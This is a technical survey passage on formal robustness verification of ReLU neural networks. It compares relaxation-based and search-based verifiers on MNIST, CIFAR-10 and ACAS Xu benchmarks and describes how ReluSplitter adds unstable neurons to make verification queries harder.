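Salman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this missing premise. They computed the best result any verifier can get by relaxing each neuron separately. They used linear programming to bound every hidden neuron, as MIPVerify can, and then the margin over each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster with 1,000 nodes, so the method is too slow for everyday verification.

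They also proved that a family of dual methods has the same limit. For ReLU networks, the best bound these methods can reach equals the best bound from the triangles, even though the methods start from the exact verification problem instead of a relaxed one. The proof does not cover semidefinite relaxations or methods that consider several neurons together.

Salman and colleagues trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs in three ways. The table converts their error bounds into shares of test images. The first two result columns give the shares proved robust by Wong and Kolter's bound and by the best single-neuron relaxation. The third gives the share that MIPVerify proved robust, with a limit of one hour per image, and the last gives the share for which it found no counterexample.

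| Training | ε | Wong and Kolter's bound | Best single-neuron relaxation | MIPVerify | Possibly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.84% |
| Undefended | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96% | 46.63% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.82% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62% | 93.89% |
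| PGD | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Linear-programming dual | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |
| Linear-programming dual | 0.2 | 58.33% | 62.50% | 63.67% | 63.67% |
| Linear-programming dual | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 40.15% |
| Linear-programming dual | 0.4 | 12.11% | 16.38% | 16.83% | 16.83% |

The two networks at ε = 0.1 can be compared directly because they have the same architecture and differ only in training. MIPVerify proved 2.8 percentage points more than the best relaxation on the network trained with the linear-programming dual, and 27.2 points more on the PGD-trained one. Replacing PGD with certified training raised the relaxation's score by 44 points and MIPVerify's by 20, so the relaxation benefited more, as the missing premise requires.

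Part of the increase may be due to greater robustness. MIPVerify timed out on some images for the PGD-trained network, so that network's adversarial accuracy could be between 65.63% and 83.75%. At the upper end, the two networks would be almost equally robust. In either case, true robustness can't explain why MIPVerify's lead shrank so much.

The undefended network shows the pattern expected between the two extremes. MIPVerify's lead over the best relaxation was 12.9 points at a radius of 0.02, 17.0 points at 0.03 and only 3.9 points at 0.05. At 0.05, MIPVerify left about 41% of the images undecided, although the network has just 200 ReLUs. Someone who tested only at that radius could conclude that search adds little, as on certified networks, but for the opposite reason.

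The best relaxation in the table proved about 9 to 10 points more than Wong and Kolter's bound on the undefended network at the two smaller radii, but only 1.1 points more on the certified network at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3 the difference on the certified network grew to 6.7 points, even though that network's training had minimized the weaker bound. A tighter relaxation can therefore still help after certified training. Salman and colleagues consider the gains at large radii less useful because the networks at those radii already misclassify many unperturbed images, 39% of them at ε = 0.3.

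Salman and colleagues also report results for a network with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. They label it PGD-trained, but the label is probably wrong, because the network's ordinary error and MIPVerify bounds are identical to those of the semidefinite-trained network in Tjeng and colleagues' tests. The best single-neuron relaxation proved 39.86% of the images robust on this network, while MIPVerify proved 69.19%. This gap is consistent with semidefinite training leaving many neurons unstable.

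In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest counterexample for ten images from each dataset. The distance found by PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the distance certified by the relaxations on the undefended and PGD-trained MNIST networks, but less than 1.5 times on the MNIST networks trained with the linear-programming dual. Results were similar on untrained networks with random weights, so ordinary training does not create the large gap on undefended networks.

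The CIFAR-10 results fit the claim less well, because the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks, however they were trained. Ten images are a small sample, and some of the gap may come from the attack, since PGD may overestimate the true distance. Still, most of the evidence that certified training nearly closes the gap comes from MNIST.

### Weaker and stronger training on the same architecture

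Ferrari and colleagues tested larger networks and newer verifiers. Their own verifier, MN-BaB, adds joint relaxations of several neurons to branch and bound, so each case starts from a tighter bound. They compared it with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method that is now part of α,β-CROWN, and with ERAN, which in this test combined PRIMA's joint relaxations with a partial mixed-integer encoding.

The percentages in the table are shares of the first 1,000 test images, or of the first 100 for the residual networks. For MN-BaB, the table gives the better result from two settings. The last column is an upper limit on the share of robust images.

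| Network | Training | ε | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Possibly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | Undefended | 0.12 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| MNIST ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.18 | 0.5% | not available | 19.2% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 46.1% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 48.2% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
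| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | PGD | 1/255 | 45% | 52% | 55% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-B | PGD | 1/255 | 66% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | PGD | 1/255 | 11% | 18% | 23% | 70% |

ERAN did best on three of the established networks and settled every image on two of them. Ferrari and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, because many researchers considered branch and bound with fast, loose bounds the state of the art. They conclude that these networks have become less relevant for testing new verifiers, and that developers should use less regularized, more accurate networks instead.

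The result on the undefended ConvSmall network complicates the claim that the benchmarks favored relaxations. ERAN proved about 75% of the correctly classified images robust, averaging 38 seconds per image, while DeepPoly had proved only 13% of a smaller sample robust at the same radius. If both tests used the same network, the image benchmarks already included a network on which search and tighter relaxations could prove far more images robust than DeepPoly could.

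If ConvSuper was trained with DiffAI, its results show that the training method alone does not make a network easy to verify. DeepPoly and DeepZ had each proved 97% of its properties at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.18 ERAN proved 0.5% and MN-BaB 19.2%, possibly because 0.18 is well beyond the radius for which DiffAI training made the bounds tight. The GPUPoly paper, however, lists ConvSuper as undefended.

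Ferrari and colleagues also report gains in certified accuracy of up to 28% on challenging networks, which appears to be a relative figure. On ResNet8-A, β-CROWN proved 18 of 100 images robust and MN-BaB proved 23, an increase of 28% but only five images. MN-BaB left another 47 possibly robust images unproven, so the bounds still needed much improvement on this network.

ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B are more useful for separating the effects of training and architecture. Both have 10,340 ReLUs. Ferrari and colleagues trained A with eight attack steps at a radius of 4/255 and B with twenty steps at 8/255, then verified both at 1/255. The table shows how many of 100 images different versions of MN-BaB proved robust. "Joint relaxation" means the verifier also used constraints on several neurons together.

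| | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 84 | 79 |
| Possibly robust | 75 | 71 |
| Single-neuron relaxation, no search | 30 | 58 |
| Joint relaxation, no search | 39 | 61 |
| Single-neuron relaxation with a standard search | 42 | 61 |
| Joint relaxation with the best search | 55 | 67 |

With the stronger training, the simplest version proved almost twice as many images robust, although slightly fewer images were possibly robust. The best version gained only 12 images, so its lead over the simplest fell from 25 images to 9. This effect does not require certified training, since both networks were trained adversarially, without a relaxation in the loss.

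Search and joint relaxation also took much longer than the simple relaxation. The average time per image rose from 0.4 to 171 seconds on ResNet6-A and from 0.7 to 38 seconds on ResNet6-B. A benchmark of only networks like B would make the simple relaxation look like a good compromise, because it proved 58 of at most 71 robust images there, averaging less than a second per image. On A it proved only 30 of at most 75. The choice of images is unlikely to explain a difference this large, since both tests used the same 100, although two networks and 100 images are a small sample.

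### Advantages that do not depend on training

The networks may not be the only reason relaxations succeeded. When researchers began testing on images, the main alternative was Reluplex, which did not support convolutional layers. A verifier that could run on a convolutional network therefore had an advantage unrelated to unstable neurons. This helps explain why relaxations replaced Reluplex on images, but not how they compare with later complete verifiers, which handle convolutions.

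Relaxations are also easier to run in parallel. The bounds on different neurons in a layer do not depend on each other, so Salman and colleagues could distribute the linear programs for one layer across many machines. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix operations, which suit graphics cards. Branch and bound can use the same operations to process many cases at once, as MN-BaB and β-CROWN do. Parallelism explains some of the success of relaxations, both on their own and as parts of complete verifiers.

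Speed depends partly on training, though, because stable neurons let GPUPoly skip most of its slowest step. Even on the undefended ConvSuper, GPUPoly took well under a second per image.

Results on ACAS Xu give another reason to credit the algorithms. ReluVal and the branch-and-bound verifier BaBSB both clearly outperformed Reluplex there, although the networks were apparently not trained for robustness. Better bounds must therefore have helped for reasons unrelated to the image benchmarks. But both verifiers also split the input region many times, so the results show that bounds are valuable within a search. They are much weaker evidence for a verifier that computes bounds only once.

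The advantage of relaxations on large networks also appears to be partly real. On one undefended MNIST network, RefineZono took minutes on images for which mixed-integer verification ran for days without finishing. In Ferrari and colleagues' tests, ERAN's partial mixed-integer encoding fell behind branch and bound on the larger CIFAR-10 networks, whose training had not made them easy to verify. Search with a general-purpose solver becomes impractical as networks grow, so a fast relaxation may be the only method that proves anything in a reasonable time.

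Tighter relaxations can improve results without any change to the network, which is strong evidence that the algorithm matters. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports substantial gains on networks from the ERAN collection from relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding into it. On the same networks, its fast bound propagation method proved more than the best possible method that uses only triangle relaxations.

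*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) argues that verifiers based on logical or mixed-integer constraints can handle larger networks only if researchers both train networks that are easier to verify and improve the solvers. On this view, a network that suits its verifier is a success. Salman and colleagues argue similarly that a relaxation with loose bounds is not necessarily a problem if the goal is to train networks with low certified error, because training can make the bounds accurate on those networks.

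This defends the networks well as products of research on robust training, but less well as benchmarks for verifiers, because someone may need to verify a network whose training they did not control. The best recent verifiers no longer rely on one approach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two top-ranked tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both combine relaxations with search. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass tight bounds from its relaxation to a mixed-integer solver, much as MIPVerify does.

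### Varying the benchmark on purpose

A basic weakness of comparing existing networks is that networks trained differently usually differ in accuracy and robustness as well as in the number of unstable neurons. Some researchers have instead changed the benchmark systematically to find out what makes it hard.

*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) introduced a generator called GDVB for this purpose. It starts from an existing query and varies the factors that affect verifiers' performance. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten factors with three settings each would give 59,049 queries. GDVB instead uses covering arrays, a method from software testing that selects far fewer combinations but still ensures, for example, that every pair of settings from different factors appears at least once. Xu and colleagues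 argue that this produces richer and less biased benchmarks than earlier ones.

This kind of design can show whether a verifier's lead depends on one type of network, because it can include both wide, shallow networks and deep, narrow ones. GDVB is less suited to isolating neuron stability. It creates new networks by distillation, so changing the architecture also changes the weights. The new network may differ in robustness, and often no one knows whether the property still holds.

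*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that avoids this problem. It makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function that the network computes, so the original and modified networks have exactly the same accuracy, robustness and counterexamples.

### How ReluSplitter makes neurons unstable

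ReluSplitter first computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input $z = w \cdot x + b$ of each neuron in a layer. By default, it selects neurons that are always active. For each one, it picks a number $\tau$ between $l$ and $u$, a positive factor $s_+$ and a negative factor $s_-$, and replaces the neuron with three new ones:

$$n_a = \max\big(s_+(z - \tau), 0\big), \qquad n_b = \max\big(s_-(z - \tau), 0\big),$$

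$$n_m = \max\Big(\frac{n_a}{s_+} + \frac{n_b}{s_-} + \tau,\; 0\Big).$$

If $z$ is greater than $\tau$, only $n_a$ is positive, and if $z$ is smaller, only $n_b$ is. In both cases the sum inside $n_m$ equals $z$, so $n_m$ always has the same output as the original neuron. Because $\tau$ lies between the two bounds, the inputs of both $n_a$ and $n_b$ can change sign, which makes both neurons unstable. The three neurons occupy two layers, and ReluSplitter passes the outputs of all other neurons through the extra layer unchanged.

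In Li and Nguyen's example, the original neuron computes $\max(x_1 + x_2 + 1, 0)$ for $x_1$ between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. Its input ranges from 3 to 7, so it is always active. With $\tau = 4.5$ and factors of 1 and −1, the replacements are

$$n_a = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 3.5,\, 0), \quad n_b = \max(-x_1 - x_2 + 3.5,\, 0), \quad n_m = \max(n_a - n_b + 4.5,\, 0).$$

The input of $n_a$ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of $n_b$ from −2.5 to 1.5. When both inputs are zero, the true value of $n_m$ is 4.5. The triangle relaxation allows $n_a$ and $n_b$ to each output up to 0.9375 at that point, so $n_m$ can be anywhere from 3.5625 to 5.4375, whereas the relaxation of the original neuron was exact.

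Interval arithmetic, however, loses no precision. The intervals for $n_a$ and $n_b$ are 0 to 2.5 and 0 to 1.5, which give $n_m$ a range of 3 to 7, the same as before. The formulas guarantee this for any permitted choice of $\tau$ and the two factors. A verifier that used only intervals would therefore prove as much about the modified network as about the original. ReluSplitter makes queries harder for verifiers that benefit from exact linear formulas or have to split on neurons, but not for those that use only intervals, the loosest relaxation.

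The two unstable neurons are also mirror images, so $n_a$ and $n_b$ are never both positive. Li and Nguyen count four times as many possible branches in their example after the change, but a verifier that uses this relationship has to split on only one of the two neurons. Such pairs are easier to handle than two unrelated unstable neurons, and they may be rare in networks that come directly from training.

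### The effect on four verifiers

Li and Nguyen tested the complete verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and nnenum. They took queries from four competition benchmarks and kept those that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. ACAS Xu supplied 156 queries and a set of fully connected MNIST networks supplied 41. For CIFAR-10, Oval21 supplied 86 queries on convolutional networks and SRI ResNet supplied 67 on residual networks. Marabou and nnenum often time out on convolutional networks, so Li and Nguyen did not run them on the CIFAR-10 queries.

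Li and Nguyen modified only the first ReLU layer of each network. In fully connected networks, they split the neurons that were always active, and in convolutional networks they split all the filters. The modified networks are larger than the originals, which could slow verifiers down even without new unstable neurons. To measure that effect separately, they made a second copy of each network with the same number of extra neurons, but with parameters that kept those neurons stable. They gave verifiers three times the original time limit on both copies and ran every test five times with different random seeds.

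The table gives running time as a multiple of the time on the original query, so a value of 2 means verification took twice as long. Li and Nguyen's own slowdown figures are lower by one because they report only the added time.

| Test set | Verifier | Stable copy, mean | Destabilized copy, mean | Destabilized copy, median | Destabilized copy, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
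| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.72 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 | 56.59 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.91 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 149.78 |
| MNIST | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 66.16 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 20.04 |
| MNIST | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 54.66 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 | 26.16 |
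| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 | 45.52 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 | 186.23 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 | 79.40 |

On MNIST, destabilizing neurons made every verifier at least six times slower on average, while most verifiers ran at about the same speed on the stable copy. The networks all computed the same function, so a difference in robustness cannot explain the slowdown. This is the best evidence that unstable neurons themselves make verification harder.

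The averages depend heavily on a few queries. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST, the mean was 12.61 but the median was 1.10. Li and Nguyen explain that many of the original queries were trivial, so fixed tasks such as loading software took up most of the running time and the extra unstable neurons had little effect on it. The effect was much larger on harder queries, and the time limit may have hidden part of it. When Li and Nguyen gave the verifiers 20 minutes for 55 modified CIFAR-10 queries that had timed out, the verifiers solved only 7.

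Much of α,β-CROWN's slowdown on SRI ResNet came from something other than instability. The stable copy alone took four times as long on average, and the verifier timed out on some stable copies even though it solved both the original and destabilized versions efficiently. NeuralSAT's results on the same networks are easier to interpret because its running time barely changed on the stable copy.

The slowdown was much smaller on ACAS Xu. One likely reason is that these queries have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region until the new neurons become stable. There may also have been fewer neurons to modify, since the wide input ranges of some ACAS Xu properties probably leave few first-layer neurons always active. Li and Nguyen do not report how many neurons they split, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

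The MNIST timeouts are the most relevant result for ranking verifiers. All four tools had solved the 41 original queries. On the destabilized versions, NeuralSAT timed out on none, nnenum on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. Adding unstable neurons thus exposed differences that were not visible on the original benchmark, but it did not favor Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. This suggests that stable neurons had not simply given modern bound-based verifiers an unfair advantage over older kinds of search, since Marabou should then have caught up when ReluSplitter removed that stability.

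NeuralSAT's result may be partly due to how it handles neurons that become stable during the search. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended NeuralSAT with a step that tightens the bounds after each decision and looks for neurons whose phase is now fixed. In their small example, linear programming raises one neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, so the verifier no longer has to split on it. Together with parallel search and restarts, this step let the extended version solve 12 times as many problems as the original NeuralSAT. An algorithm can therefore produce some of the stability that robust training otherwise provides, and this should work especially well on ReluSplitter's mirrored pairs.

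All four tools in Li and Nguyen's experiment can search when their first bounds are too loose, so the timeouts show how unstable neurons affect different combinations of bounding and search, not relaxations alone. Testing whether stable neurons help relaxations more than search would require running a relaxation-only tool such as DeepPoly on the same pairs of networks and counting how many proofs it loses.
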